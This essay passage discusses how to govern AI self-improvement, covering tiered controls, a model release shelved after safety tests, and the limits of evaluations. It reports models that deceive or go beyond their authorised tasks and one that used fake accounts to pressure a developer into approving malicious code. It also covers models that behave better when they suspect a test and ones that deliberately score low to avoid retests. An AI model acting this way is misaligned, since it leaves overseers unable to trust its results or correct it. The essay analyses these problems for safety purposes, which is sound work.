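*当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI begins to build itself"), a 2026 essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, applies the same idea in a five-tier scheme. It criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for regulating by capability and catastrophic risk without dividing the self-improvement loop into stages. Under the scheme, ordinary research assistance would need no extra controls. A system that optimises toward a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs, and one that forms its own hypotheses and changes its own structure would need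 outside tests. A system that does most of the research would need a licence and continuous audits. The scheme would in principle ban unsupervised development of full self-improvement. No system could control every stage of its own evaluation, and people would have to approve all major changes.

Rules based on configuration avoid the problem of noisy measurements. An inspector can check whether a model has permission to start training jobs far more easily than whether research has become twice as fast. But a weak model and a very strong one can have identical permissions, so these rules work better alongside a capability trigger than in place of one. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers still lack clear frameworks for thinking about how recursive self-improvement would turn out, which makes it hard to say how much either kind of rule would reduce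 the risk.

### A release that testing stopped

A trigger only starts an examination, which must be able to stop a release. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

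This is good evidence that a laboratory's own tests can block a commercially valuable product. It doesn't show how many unsafe models would pass, just as Ganesan's single refusal showed little about the Infinity Machine's gate. OpenAI also judged its own model, and it released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If a developer keeps producing candidates until one passes, each attempt should count against an error budget like the one Wu and colleagues propose.

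Shelving a model's release does not by itself stop a company's own researchers from using the model. For self-improvement, a review before internal use matters more than one before release. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes such a review.

### Models that suspect a test

The hardest problem for any of these examinations is that a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

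A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and one that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. But if it does behave differently, the effect on the test result can be large. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5% of ordinary jobs but in only 0.1% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 96% of the tests, the examiner will measure a failure rate of about 0.3%, less than a tenth of the rate in ordinary jobs.

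An examiner could look only at the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, which would be about 40 out of 1,000. If the model behaved well in all 40, the examiner could rule out a failure rate above about 7% with 95% confidence, which is too weak for most purposes. The model might also have suspected a test in some of those runs without saying so.

A better score after a model changes does not settle whether the new version is safer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK institute in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the difference.

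A strategic model could also avoid triggering a retest by deliberately scoring below the set point. Google DeepMind's current framework has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, the abilities a model would need to do this. It makes sense to measure these abilities early, while models are still too weak to hide them.

A safety argument can depend heavily on a model's limited capability. In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models could not do enough damage, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out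 misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions. If the reviewers are right, the argument weakens each time the models improve. A certificate that relies on what a model cannot do should therefore lapse when the model becomes more capable, even if it behaves the same in tests.

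Anthropic's report acknowledges that models might recognize an evaluation without evaluators noticing, and that capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may find mistakes, but Anthropic recommends treating key evidence as suspect once AI automates research, because models might have manipulated it. At that stage, the test logs and results need the same protection from the model that a kernel gives its scorers.
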